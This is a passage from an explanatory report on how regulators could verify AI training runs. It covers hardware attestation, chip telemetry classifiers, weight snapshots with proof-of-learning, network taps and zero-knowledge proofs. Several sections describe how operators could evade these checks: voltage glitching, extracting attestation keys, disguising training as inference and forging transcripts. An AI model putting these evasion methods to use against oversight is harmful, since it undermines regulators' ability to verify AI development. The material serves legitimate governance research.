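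The protection isn't complete. Gu and colleagues tried to read the H100's control registers from the host, as a dishonest cloud company might, and 99.78 percent of their attempts returned zero. But 1,042 fields returned nonzero values, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what most registers do. They also found that the driver encrypted the content of its commands to the GPU but not all the information about them. An attacker could see when the driver sent commands and might be able to repeat or drop some. The researchers reported these problems to NVIDIA.

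Confidential computing makes some kinds of reporting harder. If the hospital used it, the cloud company couldn't look inside the virtual machine to see which programs were running. But the hospital would also gain a way to prove what it had loaded. The measurement taken at startup covers the virtual machine's firmware, kernel and disk image, so it can include a monitoring program.

*Part II* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are building on this. In outline, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software the machine loads at startup. A temporary key then signs any code or data the machine loads later. This could fill the gap Wang found, because the training script would have its own signed entry.

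An auditor would still need the detailed logs to interpret the signatures, and the hospital's logs would include the letters. A program inside the protected machine could instead examine the job and sign only the result, but Petrie and Aarne treat such automatic checks as future work. None of this stops a developer from running a second job on another server without the monitoring software.

### When the owner is the attacker

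Chip security normally protects a machine's users from outsiders. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that when a regulator monitors the machine, its users may be the attackers. They can keep the machine for years, open it and practise attacks on spare parts.

Many designs do not account for this kind of attacker. *TPM-Attest* excludes attacks on the wiring between components, although a TPM on the motherboard receives its measurements through such wiring. Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA's protection does not cover opening the chip's package, though they note that an attempt would probably ruin the chip. A cheaper method is to disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature on its firmware. A chip with no defence against this may accept firmware that NVIDIA never signed.

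A cheat would gain even more by extracting a key. Someone who copied the attestation key from one H100 could sign whatever measurements the verifier expected, and the certificates would all be valid until NVIDIA found out and revoked them.

How much this matters depends on the opponent. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who would spend little and fear discovery, those who would spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught, and those who don't care who finds out. A cloud company under a national regulator mostly resembles the first kind, because its staff might talk and it could lose its business. Petrie and Aarne think software backed by today's confidential computing may be secure enough for domestic regulation, but probably not against a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted physical access. They would use it between states as a stopgap, together with tamper-evident seals,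 extra sensors and intelligence work.

### Chips that sign their own totals

O'Gara and colleagues propose measuring the workload on the chip itself. Their report grew out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. In their simplest proposal, compute accounting, a meter on the chip counts something like clock cycles, and the chip signs the total with its private key. The regulator would get a measure of the chip's activity that the operating system couldn't change. The total would only approximate the workload, because a chip can use up clock cycles while it waits for data.

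Signed totals don't reveal missing chips. The Malaysian operator could submit genuine figures from 700 H100s and nothing from the other 700. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also want to verify which chips belong to a cluster. Chips could encrypt everything they send to each other, and only chips in an approved group would receive the keys. An operator might get around this by tampering with a few chips and using them to pass data between two groups that are supposed to be separate.

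Offline licensing, a stronger measure, would penalise owners who don't report at all. The chip would do a fixed amount of work and then stop, or slow down, until its owner obtained a new licence from a regulator. The regulator would sign each licence to prevent forgery. Each licence would also include a serial number higher than the last, so that the owner couldn't use it twice, and the chip's identifier, so that the owner couldn't share it among chips. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, so parts of the idea have been in commercial use. But O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licensing for AI chips as "nascent", and would use licensing only where the risks justified it.

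False alarms are a bigger problem once hardware can react to them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a false-alarm rate that is tiny for one chip can disrupt a cluster of thousands. Suppose each chip's tamper sensor gives a false alarm once in ten years on average. A cluster of 25,000 chips would have about seven false alarms a day. If each one permanently disabled its chip, a 116-day training run would lose almost 800 chips.

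### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design is the FlexHEG, the secure processor in a protective casing that Scher and Thiergart considered for rival governments. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed that this processor handle all the data going in and out of the AI chip. An attempt to open the casing would erase the secret keys and disable the chip.

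The secure processor could count FLOP, limit the size of a cluster or check a claim about a training run. It would release only a signed result. A set number of authorised parties would have to sign any update to the rules, so no single government could change them alone. The design would be open source, which is meant to let every party check it for backdoors.

Unlike measured boot, a FlexHEG could check some of what the chip does. In their 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the secure processor, which they now call a Guarantee Processor, might repeat part of the AI chip's work and compare the results. To check one of the 192 main computing units in a Blackwell chip, the Guarantee Processor would need about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power.

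Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions.

| Method | How quickly it could be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host, backed by confidential computing | Soonest, along with firmware | Developers can run other software; physical attacks |
| New firmware for processors already in the server | Soon, if the manufacturers help | Outsiders can't easily audit it; voltage attacks |
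| Extra hardware added to existing chips | Sooner than a new chip design | An attacker may be able to detach it |
| Hardware built into new chips or circuit boards | Slowest | Needs years of work by the manufacturer |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would take one to four years to build the hardware into all the leading chip designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. Had manufacturers started when the report came out in April 2025, this would have happened between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres now under construction, so they were interested in hardware that operators can add later. One candidate is the network card, because operators can already replace it and most traffic between servers passes through it.

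The casing may be the hardest part. IBM and Private Machines sell four security devices with the highest rating under the American standard for such products. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. It is unclear how long any of them would withstand attacks by a government. These devices also protect small processors that produce little heat, but an AI chip needs powerful cooling, and technicians have to be able to replace parts that fail.

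There is no reliable price yet. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra 1 to 2 percent in normal circumstances, 5 percent if regulations demanded it and 20 percent with strong political support. The 2024 report mentioned a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The prototype wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements, and its designers were still unsure how secure a finished version could be.

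## Telling training from other work by a chip's physical readings

Hardware that can check an AI chip's work directly is still years away, but every data-centre GPU already measures its own power draw, temperature and memory use. A regulator might be able to use these readings to infer whether the chip is training a model, without seeing the program or its data. Researchers call this workload classification.

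### Why training looks different

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a forward pass, the chip runs the tokens through the model to get a prediction, and inference needs nothing more. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change to improve the prediction. An optimizer update then applies the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so for each token:

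Inference = 1 unit (forward pass)

Training = 1 unit (forward pass) + 2 units (backward pass) = 3 units

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a June 2026 paper by Robi Rahman of MIRI and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia, argues from this ratio that cheating has a physical limit. A developer can spread the extra energy use over a longer period or train on fewer tokens, but can avoid it altogether only by no longer updating the weights, in which case the model learns nothing.

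A regulator can't tell from the amount of arithmetic a chip has done whether it was training a model, because the regulator doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed. Training a model on a million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as running three million tokens through the finished model.

A total energy reading is weak evidence by itself of how much computation a chip has done. The energy an operation needs depends on the format of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work a perfect power meter might fail to rule out. On NVIDIA's A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might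 use a faster format. It fell to 0.059 when the inspector could repeat the declared work under known conditions and the operator faced further restrictions. Power readings for whole buildings are also ambiguous. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), about 10,000 H100s draw a steady 10 megawatts, but so do other large facilities.

The pattern of power use over time is more informative. When many chips train a model together, they compute at high power, exchange results at lower power and start again, about once a second. Even a single chip has a recognisable cycle. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that training is easiest to recognise by its optimizer update, a step that inference doesn't have. The chip's power briefly dips during this step, probably because memory speed limits the step more than arithmetic does.

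### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the readings NVIDIA chips already provide are enough to recognise training. They recorded nine of them once a second: power draw, temperature, memory in use, how busy the processor and the memory were, the clock speeds of both, and the traffic to and from the host. Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the chip.

The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip two generations newer than the A100. Of these recordings, 867 were of training, and in 421 of those the researchers tried to disguise it. Inference accounted for 352, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. The paper reports 162 distinct workloads, but its table adds up to 149.

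The classifier works in four steps:

1. It divides each recording into overlapping windows of 30 seconds.
2. It calculates 166 statistics for each window, such as the average power draw, how much it varies and whether the variation repeats.
3. It decides whether the chip is doing AI work at all.
4. If so, it decides between training and inference, this time ignoring absolute levels of power and memory use and looking only at patterns.

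Each decision comes from a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics, and the forest combines the results. Ignoring absolute levels in the last step makes the classifier less dependent on the particular chips and models in its examples.

The classifier labelled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 percent of the windows that contained training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of those that didn't (its false-positive rate), or about 31 in every 1,000. The windows came from 1,396 recordings, so they must include disguised ones, although Rahman and Tajdari present these as results without disguise.

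These rates suggest that the classifier would correctly flag about 8,545 of the 8,640 half-minute periods in the hospital's three-day job. If the server had spent the three days on inference instead, the classifier would have raised about 264 false flags. A regulator who reacted to every flag would waste a lot of time even on one server, and much more on a large fleet. Waiting for many flags in a row would help if the errors were random, but they could cluster in particular kinds of inference.

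Shorter windows made little difference to accuracy, which was still 98.15 percent with five seconds of data. The operator can also choose how certain the classifier must be before it flags a window. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would probably want fewer, to avoid bothering its customers.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar chips. Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to recordings from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, holding out each model in turn. Accuracy was 100 percent for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4 percent in the text and 99.8 percent in the table. The recordings used for fitting have to be varied, because a classifier fitted to a single consumer model was often right less than half the time on data-centre chips. These tests also involved new hardware more than new software, since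 the recordings used for fitting could include the same workload on another chip.

Another test omitted one workload at a time from the classifier's training data. When nobody tried to disguise the workloads, the classifier averaged 97.6 percent on the omitted one. This figure is more relevant to a regulator, who can't collect examples of every program in advance.

### When the developer disguises training

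The researchers also took turns playing the developer and the regulator. In each of five rounds, they looked for ways to make training resemble other work, then refitted the classifier with the new examples. They tried 20 families of disguise in total.

Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. To test it on new disguises, Rahman and Tajdari left one family at a time out of the training data. Average detection was 95.2 percent for disguises designed without access to the classifier. The average was 92.2 percent with the final round included, in which the developer could study the previous version of the classifier in detail. The classifier detected one of the two families from that round 87 percent of the time and the other only 43 percent, which are the paper's lowest headline figures.

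A regulator could make the classifier harder to evade by keeping it secret, but outsiders would then find it difficult to check. It would also have to stay secret while running on thousands of machines that belong to other people.

Training spread across several chips was harder to disguise. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of the disguised training, even without examples of that particular disguise. The constant traffic between the chips gives the developer more to conceal. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest favours the regulator, especially for large training runs.

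Disguising training also slows it, by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests of four types of disguise on 17 models. At the upper end, a 116-day run would take more than a year. That delay might deter a company competing to release a model more than a government with a secret project and no deadline.

Readings from outside the chip can reveal some of the extra work needed to disguise a workload. For 49 of their workloads, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug on the computer's power cable. The rest of the computer normally drew 68 to 80 watts. Some disguises raised this to 180 to 230 watts by making the computer's main processor work much harder, which the GPU's own readings didn't show.

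### What the result assumes

All of this requires true readings. That is a fairly safe assumption when a cloud customer is trying to deceive its provider, because the provider can collect the readings itself and the customer doesn't control the host's operating system or hardware. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry*, built a system that gathers about 150 types of measurement from a host while using less than 1.5 percent of its processor time. They designed it to find faults and didn't try to detect training, but it shows that a provider can collect far more than nine readings without entering the customer's virtual machine.

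An operator trying to deceive a regulator is a different matter, since it controls everything on the host. Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that the regulator would need:

- **Untampered readings.** The monitor must get its figures from a source that the operator can't alter.
- **A signed channel.** A key held in hardware must sign the readings, with protection against replaying old ones, so that nobody can substitute figures from a permitted job.
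- **A verified monitor.** The regulator must be able to confirm that the operator hasn't replaced the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

Attestation could support the third guarantee today, but the first two depend on tamper-resistant hardware that operators don't yet have. The 98.2 percent figure therefore applies much more to a cloud company monitoring its customers than to an inspector checking on that company.

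### Tests that don't trust the chip

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes, by contrast, that both the host and the chip may give false reports. An outside computer sends the chip a problem to solve and measures how long the answer takes. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer arrives late.

Three of the four tests use calculations that compete with AI work for the chip's processing units, and the fourth competes for its memory. In the fourth, the outside computer has the chip store 60 gigabytes of random data, three-quarters of the memory of a standard H100, and at unpredictable times requests a calculation that has to read it. In an experiment with a 72-billion-parameter language model, the model and the test data didn't both fit, so some of the data moved to the host's slower memory. When all the data was in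 the host's memory, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer, a delay easy to notice even across a network.

These tests show that a chip is occupied, but they can't distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues tried them alongside inference jobs and didn't calculate rates of false positives or missed detections. The three calculation tests also use extra power and slow down legitimate work, and the memory test needs so much space that a customer's large model might not fit. The tests would be most useful for chips that are supposed to be idle, where any other work would be a violation.

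An inspector can also attach a sensor instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on AI models that weren't among its examples. It caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the four unfamiliar disguises. Under the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip during the optimizer update raised that to at least 98 percent.

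Kimpson used the same kind of probe but needed no examples of training. He recorded the current during declared work and had a detector flag anything that looked different. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This approach combines an operator report with an independent measurement, and a mistake in either can make it fail. Constant alarms alert the inspector if the original recording leaves out some of the declared work. But if the recording contains training, the detector may silently miss later training.

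Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of work in a data centre with 25,000 of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* examines whether one power meter for the whole facility could detect training instead. In simulations, this method recognised at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, that disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to produce an equally good model.

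The meter has to take at least two readings a second to follow the training cycle. Rahman and Tajdari's once-a-second readings are too slow, so their classifier must rely partly on other patterns, such as changes in memory use. The facility meter, by contrast, detects only the cycle, so any other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger it.

### More detail at a higher price

Some researchers want to identify more than training. WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues, uses 24 of the chip's internal performance counters to tell families of AI models apart during inference. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it is right 87 to 93 percent of the time but adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, because it relies on a tool that programmers use to examine small pieces of code. The hospital's three-day job would take between 39 and 162 days. WAVE might suit an occasional inspection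 of a short sample, but it is too slow to run all the time. Its accuracy can't be compared directly with the 98.2 percent, since the two systems perform different tasks.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tries to recognise one kind of training from power readings. Its verifier learned only from training runs of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and then measured how closely other work resembled them. Training runs of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, came out as similar. Inference and training an image-recognition model were clearly different. BERT, an older type of language model, was near the boundary between similar and different.

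That would suit a law that applies only to large language models, because training an image classifier wouldn't trigger it. But a model with an unusual design might also fall outside the pattern. Rahman and Tajdari's broader category is less likely to miss a new kind of model, but more likely to flag training that no law restricts.

### From eight chips to a frontier training run

None of these experiments comes close to the scale that most regulators care about.

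| Study | What it measures | What the inspector has to trust | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip | The readings, the channel and the monitor | Eight GPUs in one server |
| Monfared and colleagues | Time taken to solve set problems | Neither host nor chip | One GPU |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables | The probe | One GPU |
| Kimpson | Current, compared with recordings of declared work | The probe and the recordings | One GPU |
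| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Power use of a whole facility | The meter | A simulated data centre |
| *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* | The GPU's power readings | The readings | One GPU |

The largest models that Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters. Frontier training runs use thousands of servers with different network links between them. The researchers think training will probably remain highly distinctive at that scale because it requires so much communication, and this is plausible. They cite a study of Microsoft's cloud that found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference in real data centres. But nobody in that study was trying to hide what they were running, and the simulated facility can't settle the question either. Rahman and Tajdari also tested only NVIDIA chips, so their figures don't cover Google's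 or Huawei's.

The gap in the inference examples may matter more. They didn't include a service that answers many users at once, which is how companies normally run large models. Inference makes up most of the work in at least one big cloud, so the 3.06 percent false-positive rate comes from tests that left out one of the most common workloads a classifier would encounter.

Heavy inference can look a lot like training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured their arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of these, 101 (35.3 percent) fell within the range for training. Reading long prompts looked especially similar to training, because the chip processes many tokens at once in both cases. Writing an answer one token at a time was easier to distinguish. Rahman and Tajdari therefore argue for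 studying patterns over time instead of a single measurement. Their classifier does this, but they didn't report how it performed on these 286 cases.

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. A language model typically writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the weights. Writing the answers is inference. Suppose the model writes ten answers of equal length and the developer trains on only the best one. For each token of answer length, writing the ten answers takes 10 units of computation and training on the best takes 3, so about 77 percent of the work is inference. The developer may also use separate chips for the two tasks, in which case even a perfect classifier would label most of the chips as running inference, although all of them were being used to make a new model. Rahman and Tajdari's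 categories of training runs do not include reinforcement learning.

Even a correct detection of training isn't evidence of a violation. The hospital's fine-tuning job is training that is legal under both the EU's rules and the MIRI draft treaty. Rahman and Tajdari would count a flag on the hospital's server as a success, but for a regulator looking for forbidden training it would be a false alarm. To dismiss it, the regulator would need the cloud company's bill, which shows how few chip-hours the job took.

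A large number of chips that appear to be training is harder to interpret than a small one, because it could reflect one large training run or many small ones. A thousand hospitals that each fine-tune a model on eight chips use as many chips as one developer training a single model on 8,000, and each chip's readings could look like training in both cases. Network records or customer accounts might show which chips were working together, but the regulator would need records of the training itself to find out what they had produced.

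## Recording training runs for later inspection

A developer could keep records of its training runs itself and show them to an inspector months later, so the chips wouldn't need to report continuously. Each chip would store a little evidence of what it had been doing, and the inspector would examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to explain what was on them.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out a design of this kind (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). It has three stages:

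- On the chip, firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights.
- In the data centre, the developer keeps a training transcript that explains each snapshot.
- In the supply chain, governments track chips so that inspectors know about all of them.

Shavit assumes that the developer will cheat only if it can still appear to be following the rules. Such a developer can't refuse an inspection, because refusing would make it look guilty. The assumption fits most companies under a national regulator, but not a state that is ready to abandon an agreement openly.

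### Snapshots of the weights

The weights of a large model don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them among many chips. Each chip's part, called a shard, contains millions or billions of numbers that change after every training step. Under Shavit's design, the firmware would pause the chip at random moments, copy the shard to storage on the host and hash it. The chip would keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The timing has to be unpredictable because otherwise the owner could swap in harmless weights just before a snapshot.

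The developer keeps the snapshot, and the inspector gets only the hash, so the developer can't substitute different weights later.

In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average. Even a job as small as the hospital's, which runs eight chips for three days, would produce 2.4 snapshots on average, with a 91 percent chance of at least one.

To stop owners from removing the snapshot function, the chip would accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, which would sign only versions that take snapshots. NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some GPUs. An owner with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat this protection, so inspectors would also examine the sampled chips by hand. They would check the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for tampering, since most attacks on hardware leave damage that is hard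 to hide. An owner who didn't want inspectors in the building could remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site.

### The training transcript

A shard is a list of numbers that means nothing by itself, but it can serve as a fingerprint of a training run, because repeating the run with the same data in the same order, the same settings and the same random seed produces almost the same weights. Besides the data and settings, Shavit's transcript contains full copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. Once the inspector has confirmed that a transcript leads to the snapshot, they can use the transcript to determine how much computation the run used, what kind of data went in, or how well the finished model does on a test of dangerous abilities.

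The hospital would need a transcript too, because an inspector can't tell from one shard whether it came from a large run or a small one. Developers would therefore have to keep transcripts for every run that an inspector might ask about. The hospital would have to store its settings, checkpoints and discharge letters in case an inspector asked about its run. For a job this small, showing the inspector the cloud company's bill would be much easier, provided the inspector trusted it.

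Repeating a whole run to check its transcript would cost as much as the original training. Shavit instead adapts "proof-of-learning", a method that other researchers published in 2021 to help developers prove that a model was theirs. The inspector tests only parts of the transcript:

1. The developer submits hashes of the transcript.
2. The inspector chooses a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
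3. A computer loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair and repeats the training steps that followed, using the recorded data.
4. The computer compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The segment passes if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the repeated one, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The tolerance ε is necessary because small differences in how chips round and add numbers make even honest repetitions drift apart.

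Suppose a transcript has 100 segments and ten of them are false. An inspector who re-runs five random segments has a 42 percent chance of choosing at least one false segment. Re-running 20 raises the chance to 90 percent, but requires repeating a fifth of the original computation.

The re-runs would happen on a trusted cluster with no outside connection. The developer would load the real files onto it, and the cluster would check them against the hashes, repeat the chosen segments and report only a pass or a fail. It could also test whether the run had followed the rules. The hospital's letters would have to be loaded onto the cluster, but the inspector wouldn't see them.

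### Why forging a transcript must be expensive

Proof-of-learning was meant to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who has stolen a finished model doesn't have its training records, and if forging them takes more compute than training a similar model honestly, the thief gains little from the theft. A developer hiding a forbidden run is in a stronger position because it has the true transcript and needs only a false one that leads to the same snapshot. It may also be willing to use twice the compute of the training run to avoid getting caught.

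Shavit therefore wants forgery to take as long as possible and checking to be quick. He calls a method "J-efficient and F-hard" if checking takes at most J units of time and any forgery that takes less than F is unlikely to pass. A good method would have a small J and an F well above the time needed for honest training.

A developer could falsely claim that the snapshot showed a model's random starting weights. It could also present one long forbidden run as many short ones, each starting where the last had ended. To prevent both, the rules could require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. An inspector could then check that the starting weights came from that seed.

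The developer could also be required to register a hash of its data and settings before training. The developer doesn't yet know what weights a later snapshot will capture, so it can't prepare a false history that leads to them. Registering the data in advance is harder with reinforcement learning, because much of it doesn't exist when the run begins.

No secure method for verifying training transcripts existed in 2023. Researchers had found forgeries that passed the original proof-of-learning test, and Shavit left the stronger version needed for inspections as an open problem. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, since developers have to submit transcripts before they know how inspectors will check them. That might deter a cautious developer from cheating, but inspectors still couldn't calculate how likely a forgery was to pass.

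### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because one chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough. Suppose 1 percent of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run, and each of them would show it. A randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of being innocent, so for 300 chips:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

It makes almost no difference whether the owner has 30,000 chips or 3 million, as long as 1 percent of them took part.

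Infrequent snapshots make detection harder because some of the chips used in the forbidden run will not have saved any snapshots during it. If a chip saves f snapshots per day on average, at random times, the chance that it saves at least one in t days is 1 − e^(−f × t), where e is about 2.718. The table applies this formula to the same example, with chips that worked on the forbidden run for 30 days.

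| Average time between snapshots | Chance that a guilty chip shows the run | Chance of detection with 300 chips | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short enough that every chip shows it | 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 10 days | 95% | 94% | 314 |
| 30 days | 63% | 85% | 473 |
| 100 days | 26% | 54% | 1,155 |
| 1 year | 8% | 21% | 3,796 |

A snapshot every ten days is therefore nearly as good as constant recording. More frequent snapshots would slow training for little benefit, because all the chips in a run may have to wait while one saves its weights.

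Shavit's full formula starts from the size of the run that inspectors want to catch:

Share of chips in the run = H ÷ (a × T × C)

Chips to inspect per round = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − share × (1 − e^(−f × m)))] × m ÷ T

H is the run's total FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T is the run's length in days and C is the number of chips the owner has. The inspectors visit every m days and want to catch the run with probability p. The final factor, m ÷ T, lowers the number because inspectors have several chances to catch a long run.

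For example, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, would keep 314 H100s busy for a year at their peak speed. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, that is about 0.3 percent of them. With a snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of catching the run. For a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 chips a year would be enough. A run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would require about 7,600, and one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would require 24,300, almost a quarter of the owner's chips.

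A snapshot taken before a run passed the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. The formula's full guarantee therefore applies only to runs of at least twice H. To detect any run above the limit with the same confidence, inspectors would have to set H at half the limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

A developer gains little by changing how many chips a run uses and how long it lasts. If the run uses fewer chips for longer, each round of inspections is less likely to find one of them, but there are more rounds. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely.

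Several owners could still contribute a few chips each to a joint run. To catch this, inspectors would have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. Shavit considers a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would need about 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But doubling the stock to 20 million chips would double the number of inspectors needed.

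### Missing chips and other gaps

These calculations assume that inspectors choose from a complete list of chips. If the operator in Malaysia trained a forbidden model on the 700 H100s it hadn't declared, inspectors could examine all the others and find nothing. Shavit's third stage is therefore a chip registry that starts at the factory. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and many lacked the security features the design needs.

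Shavit also left some problems on the chip unsolved. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, and different programs store them in different places. It also has to detect whether the chip is training a model, since a climate simulation has no weights to save. Until someone solved that, owners would have to exempt some chips from snapshots, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Classifiers like Rahman and Tajdari's might now help decide which chips to exempt, but a developer could try to fool them by disguising training as a simulation.

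Between rival governments, the firmware is a problem because a manufacturer could secretly help its own government by adding a way to turn off the snapshots.

### Tapping the network

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, avoids this problem by recording evidence outside the chip. The system is meant for rival states and assumes that neither will ever trust the other's processors. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that this change is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

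The owner would put its AI servers behind a small number of network links, each with a tap that copies the traffic and hashes it. The hashes leave through an optical splitter, in which glass fibres are fused so that both sides receive the same light. Inspectors can use a microscope to check the splitter for tampering. The owner keeps the traffic and recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap isn't sending out anything else.

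Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers in the same data centre. The owner, the inspector and a third party each provide some of these computers, from different suppliers. Each party's machines repeat the recorded work and check whether it produces the recorded traffic. A verdict leaves the sealed set only if all three parties' machines get the same result. If there is no violation, the verdict may contain only the hashes the inspector asked about.

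Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, but both have to trust the building's physical security. The record would be incomplete if someone ran a hidden cable around the tap, or sent data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya relies on guards, sensors and random inspections to prevent this.

The working paper also proposes replacing Shavit's tolerance with an exact match. If the owner records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and the number of requests they processed together, another computer can reproduce every rounding error. Requiring an exact match would leave much less room for forgery. So far, Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction for inference with a small model, using a program that is not yet efficient.

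Training is harder to record than inference. One tap can cover a few hundred chips serving users, and the text going in and out identifies their work. A training run may fill a whole cluster, so the tap would have to enclose the entire cluster or capture the far heavier traffic between chips. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work at the speeds of that traffic. For now, the design is better suited to showing that chips spent their time on declared inference than to reconstructing a training run. Chips that spent their time on declared inference had little left for secret training.

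A failed check can also be hard to interpret. An owner who can't produce the data behind a hash has clearly failed. But if rerunning the work gives a different result, the cause could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. An agreement wouldn't last long if it treated every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would let cheats pass off violations as errors. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate, but doesn't specify a procedure.

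Cankaya's working paper sets targets for the equipment. It should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Installation should take weeks or months, using parts that mostly exist already. Nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya presents the paper as a draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

### Proving a run without showing it

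Both designs put the developer's private data on a computer that an inspector relies on. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The hospital could prove that it had fine-tuned a particular model on a registered set of letters, and the letters would never leave its own machines. Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they became practical.

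*zkDL* (2023) claims to present the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. That same year, Shavit judged the technique far too slow for models with billions of parameters.

Fine-tuning is easier, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural starting point because a developer can leave the original model unchanged and train only a small addition to it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that hide the training examples and reveal only hashes, agreed limits and whether the run followed the policy. The proofs would catch a developer who swapped in forbidden data or skipped steps, though only within a tolerance, because they use simplified arithmetic. Another system, VeriLoRA, needs about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one training step for a model with 13 billion parameters. If the hospital's job took 1,000 steps, the proofs would take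 almost as long as the three-day job.

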